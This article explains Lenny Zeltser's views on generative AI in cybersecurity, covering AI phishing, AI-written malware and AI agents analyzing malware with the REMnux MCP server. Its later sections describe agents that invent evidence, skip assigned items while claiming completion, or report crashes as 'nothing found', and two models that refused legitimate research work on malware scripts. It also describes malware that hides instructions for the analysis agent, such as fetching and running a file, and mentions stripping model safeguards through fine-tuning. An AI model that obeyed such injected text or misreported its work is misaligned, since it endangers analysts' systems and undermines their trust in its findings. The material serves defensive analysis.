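# Lenny Zeltser on how attackers and defenders use generative AI in cybersecurity

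## Zeltser's work and view of the contest between attackers and defenders

Lenny Zeltser is a cybersecurity executive and teacher whose technical specialty is malware, or malicious software. In 2010 he released REMnux, a free Linux toolkit for taking malware apart to find out what it does. He also created FOR610: Reverse-Engineering Malware, a course on the same skill at the SANS Institute, a security training organization where he is a Faculty Fellow.

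In his business career, Zeltser managed products at Minerva Labs, which makes endpoint security software, and then joined Axonius as vice president of product. Axonius (2019) announced him as its chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for a company's security, on October 17, 2019. He has since left the post, probably around the start of 2026. A December 2025 copy of his biography page, *Security Leadership with a Business Mindset*, described the job in the present tense, but the page now uses the past tense and names no new employer. By March 2026, the podcast Enterprise Security Weekly was interviewing him about his six years in the job. Axonius sells software that tracks a company's devices and accounts, so Zeltser's advice to keep an inventory favors the kind of product it sells.

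### Basic terms

Most of what Zeltser published in the second half of 2026 concerns AI, and he assumes readers know some of the vocabulary. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that writes, summarizes and explains language and code. For example, it can describe in plain English what a scrambled script from a suspicious email attachment would do. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools so that it can choose and carry out steps toward a goal. To investigate the same attachment, an agent can pick an analysis program, run it, read the output and decide what to run next. It can reach those programs through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which is software that gives agents access to tools or data through an open standard. Zeltser offers one for REMnux.

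In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an AI reads and tries to make it act against its user's wishes. One of Zeltser's examples is a malware sample containing text addressed to the AI agent reading it, such as a request to fetch and run a file.

The other two terms are older than LLMs. Triage is a quick first assessment of an alert, report or file to decide whether it deserves further work. For example, a company that pays outsiders for bug reports may set aside exact duplicates. An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as a domain name or file hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents), that can reveal an intrusion on other systems. If malware on one laptop contacts a particular domain, defenders can search their logs for other machines that contacted it.

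### The defender's dilemma

Zeltser sets out his general view of the contest in an essay that doesn't mention AI. Security Magazine published it on August 14, 2024, as *How to transform the defender's dilemma into the defender's advantage*, and his own site has an undated version, *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*. The defender's dilemma is an old saying in the trade that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. Zeltser thinks the saying is demoralizing and false.

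Zeltser's argument starts from the stages of an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, groups those methods by purpose. Attackers typically begin with reconnaissance (studying the target), then move to resource development (preparing websites, accounts and tools) and initial access (getting in), and several more stages remain before they reach their goal. They have to complete every stage, so the defender, Zeltser argues, can foil the attack by interfering with any of them. He credits the idea to two other practitioners: Richard Bejtlich, who wrote of "the intruder's dilemma" in 2009, and David Bianco, who proposed "the attacker's dilemma" in 2023 and added that attackers usually know their target's network imperfectly.

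This overstates the chain a little. ATT&CK is a catalog of purposes, and an intruder can skip some of them, which gives defenders fewer chances to interfere. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password doesn't need to seek higher privileges.

The saying and the reply can both sound right because the saying is about repeated attempts and the reply is about the stages within one attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion has six stages and the defender has a one-in-five chance of stopping it at each. A single attempt then succeeds about 26% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself six times), so even a defender who is mediocre at every stage stops roughly three attempts in four. But an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If the defender's chance at each stage rises to one in two, the attacker's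 chance falls to under 2% for one attempt and about 15% for ten. The long chain therefore helps the defender, but how much depends on how good the defender is at each stage and how easily the attacker can start again. Zeltser partly concedes the second point when he writes that a foiled attacker has to adjust tactics, since an attacker who adjusts has not given up.

The saying is most plausible for initial access, where attackers can most easily start again after a failure. They can try any employee's inbox, internet-facing server or forgotten account, and they lose little if an attempt fails. Zeltser doesn't distinguish initial access from later stages in the essay, but Bianco does in a talk, *Five Lies and a Truth*, as do the show notes to Enterprise Security Weekly's *Transforming the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* (2024), an episode about the essay with Zeltser as guest.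 According to the show notes, the saying has some truth at the point of entry, but the advantage then shifts to the defender. The notes call this the "Home Alone" effect, after the film in which a boy defends his familiar house against burglars who don't know it.

Once an intruder gets in, the advantage in knowledge shifts to the defender. The intruder starts with access to one machine or account and has to look around to learn which server holds the payroll and who may open it, which leaves traces. The network's owners already know these things, or could, and they can also change the network's layout. Zeltser compares this to the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where the English took up a position between two woods and a much larger French force had to attack through the gap. His modern equivalent is single sign-on, in which employees reach all their online applications through one login service.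 An attacker who wants any of those applications must go through that service, where the company can demand a second proof of identity and watch for odd behavior. *The Myth of the Adversary Advantage*, from the industrial security company Dragos, also rests on the defender's power to shape the environment in which the attacker operates.

"Or could" matters a good deal here. Zeltser describes the advantage as an ability that defenders have to develop, and he lists four preparations:

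1. Keep a continuously updated inventory of hardware, software, online services and user accounts, and know what each is for.
2. Shrink the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to exploit, by patching software, switching off what nobody needs and enforcing single sign-on.
3. Rank the remaining weaknesses by how much the affected system matters to the business.
4. Fix them in a controlled way, and measure whether the fixes are working.

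In a later essay, *What Being a CISO Taught Me About Security Leadership*, Zeltser adds network isolation and time. According to research he cites, security chiefs stay about three years on average, and he thinks knowledge of the network keeps growing well beyond that. This means many organizations lack the advantage he describes. A company with no inventory and a new security chief may know its network less well than an intruder who has spent two weeks mapping it.

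### One intrusion, stage by stage

A hypothetical but ordinary attack shows where the argument is strong. A criminal group wants the customer records of a company with 500 employees. It collects names and job titles from public profiles, registers a domain one letter away from the company's, and builds a copy of the company's login page. The group has now completed two stages, and the defenders have had almost no chance to interfere because this all happened on other people's computers.

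The group then emails all 500 employees, and eight of them type their passwords into the fake page. If the company routes its logins through single sign-on with a second factor, the passwords alone are useless. But the page can pass a victim's one-time code to the real login service as the victim types it, and this works once, logging the group in as a marketing employee. The login service flags the session because it comes from an unfamiliar country, but it's lunchtime and nobody reads the flag. So far the saying has held up, because protecting the other 499 accounts didn't keep the group out.

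From the marketing account, the group reaches the company's remote-access service and, through it, the internal network, where it looks for the records. In a careless company, an old reporting server from a finished project still holds a copy of the customer database, and its password still works. In a company that followed Zeltser's advice, someone has already found that server in the inventory, asked what it was for, and switched it off, so the group tries the live database, which accepts connections only from two application servers. The attempt fails and sets off an alert, and an analyst who knows the environment will see at once that a marketing account has no reason to connect to that machine. If the group somehow gets past this too, it still has to copy the records out, and a large transfer to an unknown address gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

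Zeltser is right that one mistake in marketing need not let the attack succeed. Among his preparations, the missing server and the closed database stop the group even if no one is watching, but the flagged login and the alert help only if a person or a program acts on them before the group takes the records. Alex Gaynor made a related point in 2018 in *The worst truism in information security*, arguing that defenders give intruders an advantage when they overestimate their own ability to detect them.

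### Intruders who finish first

Speed is the hardest problem for the argument, because a fast enough intruder can be gone before defenders use what they know about the network. *Fight back faster* (2026), an article from CIO.com, cites a study of more than 750 major incidents by Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Attackers went from initial access to data theft in as little as 72 minutes, four times as fast as the year before, and scans for a newly disclosed weakness began within 15 minutes. In the invented case, the theft could be over before the analyst returned from a long lunch. Bejtlich wrote that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to "initiate incident response", but the response still takes time to complete.

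The 72-minute figure describes the fastest cases, and Palo Alto Networks sells the kind of product that such a figure helps promote. Fast attacks are also not new. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a security researcher who took part in several botnet takedowns points to the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. He argues that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks are old and that none of them requires AI. This seems right for the half of Zeltser's advantage that comes from closing off ways in, since a server that somebody switched off two years ago is as safe from a fast intruder as from a slow one. Attackers' speed does matter for the other half, the alerts that somebody has to act on.

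Zeltser doesn't address the objection in the essay. The closest he comes is a passing recommendation to "deploy automated response measures." In his later essay on being a CISO, he observes that a weakness on an isolated system is less urgent than the same weakness on one that faces the internet. This is a fair answer to the 15-minute scans, because a patch can wait if attackers can't reach the system. He answers the problem of theft in 72 minutes differently in the Security Autonomy Matrix, his August 2026 framework for recording how much authority each security AI agent has. There he describes an agent that could contain a routine intrusion "the moment the detection fires," within limits that people set beforehand. This accepts the objection's premise that a person's approval may come too late, but it also makes the defense depend on the detection being correct.

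Zeltser's 2024 argument is about security in general. It would apply equally to an intruder who didn't use AI, and the automated measures he had in mind could be a short script. Even in the later essay on being a CISO, AI appears only as one more item to inventory.

He is more explicit in an undated post, *The Eternal Cycle of Cybersecurity*, which compares attackers and defenders to predators and prey and calls equilibrium the goal because neither side ever wins. When criminals began renting out ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, the cost of an attack fell. Defenders invested in backups, and the criminals turned to stealing data and threatening to publish it. Zeltser places AI in the same cycle, writing that the tools can amplify both sides, but he doesn't say which side benefits more. The post fits a little awkwardly with the essay. The two are compatible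 if a single well-prepared organization can hold the advantage while the internet as a whole stays in equilibrium, though on that reading the organization has to keep up its defenses to keep the advantage.

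## What attackers gain from generative AI

Zeltser has written very little about how attackers use generative AI. In the posts he published between June 18 and November 3, 2026, he discusses only one AI-related attack technique, prompt injection, which targets the defender's own AI agent. In August he mentions phishing only as mail that an agent has to remove from mailboxes, and he doesn't discuss who or what wrote it. In July he wrote about AI lowering the cost of building software. Cheaper software should help malware authors too, but he was discussing whether security vendors can hold their market position, and he doesn't extend the point to criminals. The AI sessions on the SANS Institute's *Lenny Zeltser* page cover agent autonomy and AI-assisted malware analysis, not attackers' use of AI.

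Zeltser appears not to have commented on AI-written phishing, or on AI letting less skilled people produce malware. He made one prediction about impersonation, long before LLMs, and his only remark on the balance between attackers and defenders is that AI tools can amplify both. Almost all the evidence on what attackers gain therefore comes from other people.

### Phishing messages

LLMs help phishing attackers most with researching their targets and writing plausible messages. In an early test, a team at IBM got a model to produce a convincing phishing email in five minutes. The same work usually takes the team about 16 hours, not counting server setup. LLMs help less with the other steps of a campaign: choosing targets, building a page that collects passwords, getting the message past the mail filter, and using the passwords before anyone notices.

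Writing a separate message for each of the 500 employees in the earlier example would take 8,000 hours at 16 hours per message, or about four years of one person's work. With AI, at five minutes per message, it would take about 42 hours. Few criminals would ever have spent 8,000 hours on this, which is why most people get generic phishing and only a few valuable targets get messages written for them. The comparison slightly overstates AI's advantage, because a tailored message also requires research on the recipient.

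In a study first released in late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested whether AI can also research the targets. Their tool looked up public information about each person, used it to build a profile, and wrote an email to match. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked the link in their email.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control group) | 12% |
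| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| Produced by AI with a person's help | 56% |

The information the tool gathered was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants, and the profile was wrong for 4%.

An even split would put only about 25 people in each group, so a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 73% could easily produce a result of 54%. The study therefore can't establish that AI is exactly as good as an expert. The gap between 12% and 54% is too wide to be chance, but it mostly reflects the difference between generic and personal messages, since the human experts achieved the same improvement. With AI, attackers can produce personal messages without an expert's time.

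A click is also only an early step in an attack. Someone who opens a link may close the page without typing a password, and an attacker who gets the password still has to pass any other checks the login service requires. The study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. These would probably make fewer mistakes when researching targets. It's less clear that many more people would click, because the older models already roughly matched the experts.

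Defenders can use the same models. Heiding and colleagues also asked LLMs to judge whether emails were suspicious, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized more than 90% of the phishing with few false alarms. But a researcher told Columbia Magazine that, in practice, AI had probably helped scammers evade spam filters and fool more people, though the research had found no entirely new forms of trickery. Both findings can be right if the filters in use were cruder than an LLM, which is slower and costs more to run on every message.

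AI companies train their models to refuse this kind of work, but in a May 2025 article for Lawfare, Heiding and a co-author pointed out that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training, or run a local copy that has none. Attackers do seem to be getting the help they want. KnowBe4's *Attackers Are Using AI to Automate Social Engineering* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company ReliaQuest, who found clues in real incidents that attackers had used AI to generate phishing pages and make their messages more fluent. The same researchers saw attackers pose as makers of AI tools to get people to install malicious browser extensions, which exploits the popularity of generative AI without requiring the attacker to use it.

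### Impersonation and other social engineering

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving access, money or information. Phishing is one form of it, and another is chatting with a victim while posing as a friend. In *When Bots Chat With Social Network Participants*, Zeltser wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before scammers who pose as friends invested in bots that were hard to tell from humans. The post is undated, but one of its examples comes from AOL Instant Messenger, which closed in 2017.

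Zeltser's examples show what scammers' chat bots lacked before LLMs. In one chat, a person using a stolen Facebook account claimed to be stranded in London after a robbery. In another, apparently run by a bot, the supposed friend offered a gift card from an American store. When the victim said they lived in Germany, the supposed friend told them to hurry while the cards lasted. An LLM could have switched to German and named a German shop. Zeltser observed that scammers could already hire people cheaply to do the chatting, so the saving on each conversation may be modest. The larger gain is that one operator can keep up many conversations at once, in languages the operator doesn't speak.

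Zeltser correctly anticipated where attacks were heading, though he was thinking of text. The researcher in Columbia Magazine describes taking a short video clip of someone from social media and using AI to generate a fake video of them or a copy of their voice for phone calls. The caller types what to say, and the victim hears it in a familiar voice. People can therefore no longer rely on hearing someone's voice over the phone to confirm who they are.

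The attacker still needs a believable reason for the request, a channel the victim trusts, and a victim who can do what the attacker wants. A perfect copy of a chief executive's voice is of little use if the company requires a second employee to approve every large payment, or if the person who took the call hangs up and dials the executive's usual number.

After someone used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in 2025, one expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) recommended passkeys, which prove identity through a physical device such as a phone or a security key. Passkeys are very effective against phishing because they work only with the genuine website. The fake login page in the earlier example would have had no code to pass along, however good the email was. Passkeys are less effective against a fake phone call, because the person who answers isn't logging in to anything.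 The expert also suggested watching for unusual typing speed, locations or login habits, but this is less effective against fake calls for the same reason.

### Malware from less skilled people

An LLM can write malicious code for someone who couldn't write it alone, but that person must still get the program onto a victim's computer, keep it running, control it and turn the access into money. The code may also need work. Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* examines whether published security reports can serve as the description in "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes it. More detailed reports led to more accurate code, but in most cases someone with technical skill still had to turn it into a working tool. AI models have since become much better at programming, so this probably takes less skill now.

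Trend Micro also noticed that attackers can mislead investigators by copying the traits a report attributes to a known group, so that new malware looks like that group's work. This benefit matters more to skilled attackers.

TechRadar's *Vibe coded threats shift again* describes a case that suggests what less skilled attackers can do with AI. Analysts at the security company Huntress found a script, apparently written by AI, that surveyed the accounts and machines on a victim's network. The intruders combined it with existing tools for finding shared folders and copying data out quickly. The script generated a lot of activity for defenders to notice, and they detected and removed the intruders. Huntress inferred from the quality of the script that the attackers were probably low-skilled.

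The case does show a real change for older antivirus tools, which look for files that match known malware. A script newly written for one victim won't match any known malware. In his June 2026 template for malware reports, Zeltser refers to David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are easier to change than traces of behavior. Zeltser doesn't apply the ranking to AI, but it fits well. With AI, creating a new file takes almost no effort, while a program that surveys a network still has to send the same kinds of requests.

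Marcus Hutchins, the researcher behind MalwareTech, makes a similar argument in Expel's *AI malware*. Criminals controlled networks of hundreds of thousands or millions of infected machines before LLMs existed, so a shortage of malware never held them back. Expel adds that tools watching a program's behavior don't depend on what its code looks like. This is a good answer to the fear that endlessly changing code will defeat all detection, though Expel sells detection services.

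Two counts of AI-related malware seem to conflict. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found more than 22,000 distinct files that matched its AI-focused detection rules between February 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42's August 2026 review covers 405 samples that integrate AI, only 12 of which had appeared on its customers' protected computers.

Arctic Wolf's rules search files for patterns. A file could match if AI appeared to have written its code, if it had the typical structure of LLM output, if it contacted an AI service while running, or if it contained traces of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Unit 42 counted malware with AI built into it, which is much closer to the files in Arctic Wolf's count that contact an AI service than to the count as a whole. A password-stealing program that a chatbot wrote for a criminal, but that doesn't use AI when it runs, can match Arctic Wolf's rules but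 doesn't belong among Unit 42's 405.

The companies also looked in different places. Arctic Wolf searched malware repositories, which collect suspicious files whether or not they have harmed anybody. One author can produce hundreds of slightly different files, and a file used against a thousand companies counts only once. Unit 42's figure of 12, about 3% of its samples, is better evidence of actual use, but it covers only computers that the company protects. The other 393 samples could include both experiments and malware aimed at other companies' customers.

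So attackers may often use AI to write malware but rarely build it into the malware itself. A practical reason to expect this is that defenders may notice malware connecting to an AI service during an attack, and the AI company can close the account it uses. Attackers avoid both risks if they use AI only to write the malware beforehand.

Neither count measures how many unskilled people have become able to attack. Arctic Wolf concludes that AI lowered the barrier for them. This is plausible, but experienced programmers use AI too, and a file that matches a rule doesn't show whether its author was skilled. The count of matching files may also be too high, because a rule may match a harmless file, or too low, because an author who tidies up AI-written code may leave nothing for the rule to find.

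### Whether AI favors the attacker

In March 2026, Kevin Mandia (founder of the incident response company Mandiant), Alex Stamos (a former security chief at Facebook) and Morgan Adamski (a former executive director of US Cyber Command) warned that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. An attacker can start exploiting a flaw as soon as it is found. Defenders can use AI to search their own software for flaws and help write the fixes, but the software's maker then has to test each fix, and every customer has to install it, sometimes on equipment that can't be switched off during working hours.

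In September, a group of officials and executives argued that simple attacks still matter more than novel AI attacks. An intruder with a working password doesn't need an undiscovered flaw, and many companies are still slow to fix known ones. On this view, a security chief who spends the year preparing for the novel attacks may overlook a missing second login factor that lets an intruder in.

The March warning and the September view conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the supply of new flaws and the second is about how intruders get in today. The September view would become harder to defend if intruders regularly used newly found flaws to enter companies that had done the basics well. It also doesn't mean that AI is irrelevant for now, because phishing is a simple attack and the study by Heiding and colleagues suggests that AI makes good phishing much cheaper.

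Daniel Miessler, a security writer whom Zeltser cites on other matters, argues that whoever has the fullest picture of the target will win (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*). He expects attackers to have the advantage for three to five years, after which defenders will overtake them because the defenders' AI will be able to draw on internal knowledge. He expects less advanced defenders to wait much longer. Zeltser similarly argues that defenders can know their network better than an intruder does, but Miessler thinks they will need some years to benefit from this. His dates are a guess, but it is sensible to tie the defenders' advantage to internal knowledge, since an AI system can't use an inventory that nobody has made.

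In his post on the cycle of attack and defense, Zeltser treats the balance between the two as a question of spending. In his view, attackers who get in too easily are spending more than they need to, and so are defenders who block every attack. If AI makes attacks cheaper, some defenses that used to be good enough no longer will be, and a company will have to decide which ones are worth improving.

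In another undated essay, *The CISO's Mindset*, Zeltser expects that reducing the attack surface will remain among the most effective ways for defenders to keep an edge, and he discusses AI only as something for security leaders to evaluate and adopt. Reducing the attack surface protects against both dangers that people were arguing about in 2026, because a server that no longer exists has no flaws to find and no password to steal. It does much less for systems a company can't do without, such as email and the login service, where the company still has to patch each flaw before an attacker uses it.

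## How AI agents help analyze malware

Malware analysts study a program's code without running it (static analysis), run the program in an isolated lab and watch what happens (dynamic analysis), or do both. They use many specialized tools, and malware authors scramble their code to slow the analysis.

An LLM can read a malicious script pasted into a chatbot, but Zeltser argues in *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* that general models lack the practitioners' knowledge and access to tools that malware analysis requires. A model needs that knowledge to choose the right tool for a file and interpret the tool's output. Without the tools, it has to infer what the code would do from the code alone.

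Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, tested how well models analyze malicious scripts without tools. They gave ten models 634 real scripts and asked for the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file names that could serve as indicators of compromise. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found 62% of the indicators, and 69% of what it reported was correct. It found 92% of the indicators that appeared in plain view but only 35% of those that a script assembled through its own logic. The researchers also gave a small open model text-decoding utilities and trained it on the task, which roughly corresponds to Zeltser's tools and knowledge. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 31% to 48%. Zeltser seems to be right that models lack tools and knowledge, though just over half of the small model's answers were still wrong after it received them.

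### From a file to a first assessment

Zeltser's remedy is the REMnux MCP server, which came with version 8 of the toolkit. Help Net Security's *REMnux v8 brings AI integration to the Linux malware analysis toolkit* (2026) reported the release on February 17, 2026. In *REMnux v8*, Zeltser calls the AI support the release's most notable change.

Zeltser divides the work into four roles. The analyst asks the questions, decides what matters and checks the findings. The AI agent plans the steps, runs tools, interprets their output and writes code when no existing tool will do. The MCP server connects the agent to the tools and supplies guidance on using them. REMnux is the machine where the tools run. Zeltser told Help Net Security that the hardest part of the design was giving the agent enough guidance to use the tools well while leaving it free to think creatively.

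Suppose an analyst asks the agent about a suspicious Windows program. The server first detects the file type, because most of the toolkit's 200-plus tools are useless for any given file. It then runs the relevant ones at one of three depths. At standard depth, a single request from the agent runs about 16 tools on the program.

The server also has to interpret each tool's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success and anything else means failure, but some analysis tools don't follow this. For example, capa, which lists what a program appears able to do, returns 14 when a file is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted to hide its contents. A server that treated 14 as a failure would report an error, and the agent might ignore a useful finding.

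Next, the server collects possible indicators from the tools' output. It leaves out file hashes because the tools usually computed them. If the combined output exceeds about 32 KB, the server gives the agent a summary of the main findings and indicators and saves the rest to files. An LLM can take in a limited amount of text at once, and raw output from 16 tools could crowd out the analyst's question.

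A summary can mislead, however. According to the REMnux documentation, "clean" means only that the server read a tool's output and found nothing, so showing that the file is harmless takes other evidence. Earlier versions also marked tools "clean" when the server couldn't interpret their output. The current version labels those tools "not assessed."

### A worked example

In *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer*, Zeltser describes how an AI agent analyzed a 4.2 MB Windows program. The agent worked largely on its own and made more than 30 tool calls. The first scan ran 16 tools in 51 seconds and found a self-extracting archive containing a program written in AutoIt, a scripting language for automating Windows.

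The agent opened the archive and found nine files, including Boston.vss, Apr and Dad. Boston.vss was a script whose author had hidden the commands by replacing letters with variables. For example, "Toolbox" stood for t and "Pointing" for s, so only the e was visible when a later line used the command "set". The agent worked through more than 50 of these substitutions and found that the script assembles a program on the victim's computer. The script writes the two letters that begin every Windows program, adds the contents of four other files, and starts the result.

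The agent then wrote Python code to assemble the same program without running it. The models in the study by Kim and colleagues usually failed at this kind of puzzle, but here the agent could test its answer. If it had misread the script, the pieces would probably not have formed a valid Windows program.

A deeper scan of the assembled program took about seven minutes and produced 22 matches from YARA, which compares files with rules describing known patterns. The matches pointed to keystroke logging, screenshots and tampering with other processes. Another tool, capa, found code for reading credit card numbers. The agent concluded that the program steals information.

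Zeltser adds that labels from YARA and capa come from pattern matching and are "indicative rather than definitive." Some of the 22 matches may describe AutoIt rather than this malware, because a compiled AutoIt program includes the software that runs the script, and that software can read keys, capture parts of the screen and edit Windows settings whatever the script does. The walkthrough also doesn't show the agent decrypting the configuration files that the program loads when it starts. Its list of indicators has two file hashes and no domain or address, so it gives defenders only the type that attackers can change most easily.

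The stated time of about eight minutes probably covers little beyond the tools' running time. The two scans alone took 478 seconds, or just under eight minutes, which leaves almost no time for the model to read the script or write the Python code.

Zeltser's *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer* describes a second case, in which some tools misidentified a fake browser installer as AutoIt and as a file packed with UPX, a common compression program. The agent tried to unpack it both ways and failed, which was the first clue that the labels were wrong. It eventually read the documentation for the installer's unusual archive format and wrote a program to list the three files inside. The agent never extracted them, and a simulated run of the installer stopped before the second stage, but the files' names and sizes were enough to suggest how the attack worked.

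### Confirmation bias

Zeltser's main example of missing knowledge is GetProcAddress, a Windows function that programs use to look up other functions while running. Malware authors use it to hide which functions their programs need. But most ordinary Windows programs use it too, so its presence is almost no help in telling whether a file is malicious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of malicious programs and 95% of harmless ones use the function GetProcAddress. If a file had an even chance of being malicious beforehand, finding the function would raise that chance to only 51%. Ten independent findings of this strength would raise it to only about 60%. But an agent that reads ten lines labeled "suspicious" may confidently report that the file is malware, because it treats the labels as conclusions and each one seems to confirm the last.

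To address this, the server changes the wording of its findings but leaves the detection rules alone. It labels findings "notable" instead of "suspicious" and prompts the agent to consider harmless explanations and state how confident it is. According to the source code published by Glama, a directory of MCP servers, when a file matches a known malware family, the server advises the agent to write that the file "matches signatures associated with" the family, not that it belongs to the family. The server also instructs the agent to treat a family name in the filename as an unverified lead, since anyone can rename a file.

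A related safeguard distinguishes text found in a file from code that can act. A program may contain a website's address because it contacts the site or because a programmer left the address in an unused library. The server can check whether any code refers to the text, and it marks whether each of capa's findings rests on instructions or only on data. Even when capa matches instructions, the program may never run them.

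No one has published a comparison of the agent's verdicts with and without the neutral wording. The wording also addresses only one kind of error, which is flagging harmless programs as malicious. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge Windows programs from reconstructed source code and static analysis results. It missed 49 of 120 malicious programs from 2025 and wrongly flagged 4 of 28 harmless ones. This was a small test of an older model without Zeltser's tools, but if a model already misses this much malware, encouraging it to look for innocent explanations may lead it to miss more.

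### What to delegate and what to check

In September 2026, Zeltser published a one-page cheat sheet, *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*. It suggests that analysts give the agent tasks such as:

- triage, where the agent drafts initial findings
- parsing, where it writes a script to pull the useful parts out of bulky tool output
- decoding, where it writes a script to recover hidden text or code
- detection, where it drafts rules for finding the malware on other systems
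- reporting, where it drafts the account of the analysis

An analyst can check a decoding script by running it to see whether it produces readable text, and can test a detection rule on both malicious and harmless files. Triage summaries and reports are much harder to check because they can read well and still be wrong. Zeltser therefore leaves verification and the final conclusions to the analyst, even when the agent plans and carries out everything else.

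| What the analyst checks | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| The log contains the tool output that the agent cites | The agent invented the evidence |
| Each indicator came from the malware | The agent reported text from a tool's own banner or help page |
| Every tool finished its work | The agent reported a crash or timeout as "nothing found" |
| The agent covered every assigned item | The agent skipped some and said it was done |
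| A different method supports each important claim | One tool misidentified the file, or the program never uses the code in question |
| Packing or resistance to debugging has no innocent explanation | The agent called clean software malicious |
| The agent derived its findings from the file itself | The agent repeated somebody else's report |
| Later conclusions don't depend on a claim that proved wrong | An early mistake survived in the final report |

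The banner mistake happens in practice. *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), by an analyst at the German security company G DATA, describes giving two OpenAI models a malicious Office document. Both reported a suspicious domain that was really the website of the tool they had used to open the file. Blocking that domain would have cut a company's analysts off from the tool's website without affecting the attacker.

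To prevent mistakes, Zeltser also advises describing the file in neutral terms and hiding earlier reports, because the agent may adopt their conclusions. He suggests asking narrow questions, such as what one function does, so that the answers are easier to check. Sometimes the agent won't answer. Kim and colleagues had to leave two Claude models out of their results because the models refused to work on the scripts. In such cases, Zeltser advises trying again, narrowing the request or joining the AI company's program for researchers.

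### Malware that addresses the agent

Malware authors can also put prompt injections in their programs. A basic step in malware analysis is extracting the readable text from a file. An agent receives that text in the same stream as its instructions, so it may follow a request hidden in it.

The REMnux server gives agents instructions to treat all tool output as untrusted, but the project's documentation warns that a determined attacker can get around them. The server doesn't filter out text meant to manipulate the agent, because analysts need to see exactly what the attacker wrote and the attempt is itself a finding. Safety therefore depends mostly on limiting what a manipulated agent can reach.

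*Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a lab with two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on an isolated network. One runs the Windows malware. The other runs REMnux, with its tools and usually the agent, and also imitates the internet. When the malware looks up a website, REMnux answers with its own address, so the malware keeps going and the analyst can watch what it tries next.

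The agent usually needs one real connection, because few analysts can run a capable AI model on their own equipment. Zeltser recommends a short list of allowed destinations, which may contain only the AI provider. If the agent follows hidden instructions to fetch a file from the attacker's server, the connection should fail. The analyst can replace a damaged REMnux machine with a clean copy. An agent running on the analyst's everyday computer is riskier, because it might have access to personal files and passwords.

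These measures reduce the harm but don't rule it out. Restrictions enforced from outside the agent's machine are stronger than those inside it. Every destination the agent is allowed to reach is a possible way out. The AI provider also receives text extracted from the malware, which may include information about a victim, so REMnux advises users to choose a provider they trust with that data.

The isolation also limits what the agent can do. In the fake Chrome case, the agent downloaded the malware itself and later looked up the archive format online. If it had been allowed to connect only to the AI provider, it could have done neither unless the analyst opened another connection or supplied the files. A network restriction also can't prevent hidden text from causing the agent to call the malware harmless, which is another reason for an analyst to check the verdict.

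### Beginners, experts and the missing measurements

Zeltser says that AI makes both entry-level and experienced analysts more efficient and gives beginners access to techniques they might not otherwise have. The G DATA analyst, with 11 years of experience, was at first hostile to the idea but came to agree with part of it. Someone in an online chat had asked for help unpacking malware, and the analyst spent half an hour reaching its second stage. Moments later, a relative beginner posted a script written with AI that unpacked every stage.

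The analyst then built a lab with REMnux on one machine and Windows on another, though it's unclear from the account whether the lab used Zeltser's MCP server. The analyst had originally spent about six hours analyzing one difficult file and writing a decryption script for it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script in 30 minutes. The comparison slightly favors the models because their scripts worked only for that file, while the analyst's also worked for similar ones. The analyst estimated that even with another hour to check and generalize the result, the work would take a quarter of the original time.

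The models did much worse at writing reports. The analyst tested them on familiar malware and found frequent mistakes in the indicators and the relationships between files, even after five rounds of automated checking. The models also misjudged which findings mattered. When they could see antivirus scanners' verdicts, they mostly copied them, which is little help with files the scanners got wrong. The analyst worries that people without the relevant background will believe such reports because they look technically convincing.

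This fits Zeltser's advice to verify everything, but it weakens the claim about beginners. The beginner in the chat succeeded because anyone can run an unpacking script and see what comes out. With the malicious Office document, GPT-5.1 found the hidden attack only after the analyst told it which known weakness to look for, something a beginner might not have known. Zeltser recommends that analysts learn the essentials, including assembly language (the low-level instructions a processor runs), so they can judge what the agent finds. AI can let beginners do more before they have learned to tell when it is wrong. Portland State University's *Using the REMnux MCP Server with Claude Code* shows that a malware course already teaches with the tool, but it doesn't measure whether students learn more or make fewer mistakes.

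No independent test of Zeltser's tool appears to exist. In the summary of a talk at the Blue Team Con conference, Zeltser (2026) reports full investigations of real malware in about 10 minutes with 25 to 30 tool calls. He doesn't say how long people took on the same files, how many errors the agent made or how long people spent checking its work. The checking time could matter most, since an analyst who spends two hours checking a 10-minute investigation saves much less time than the 10-minute figure suggests.

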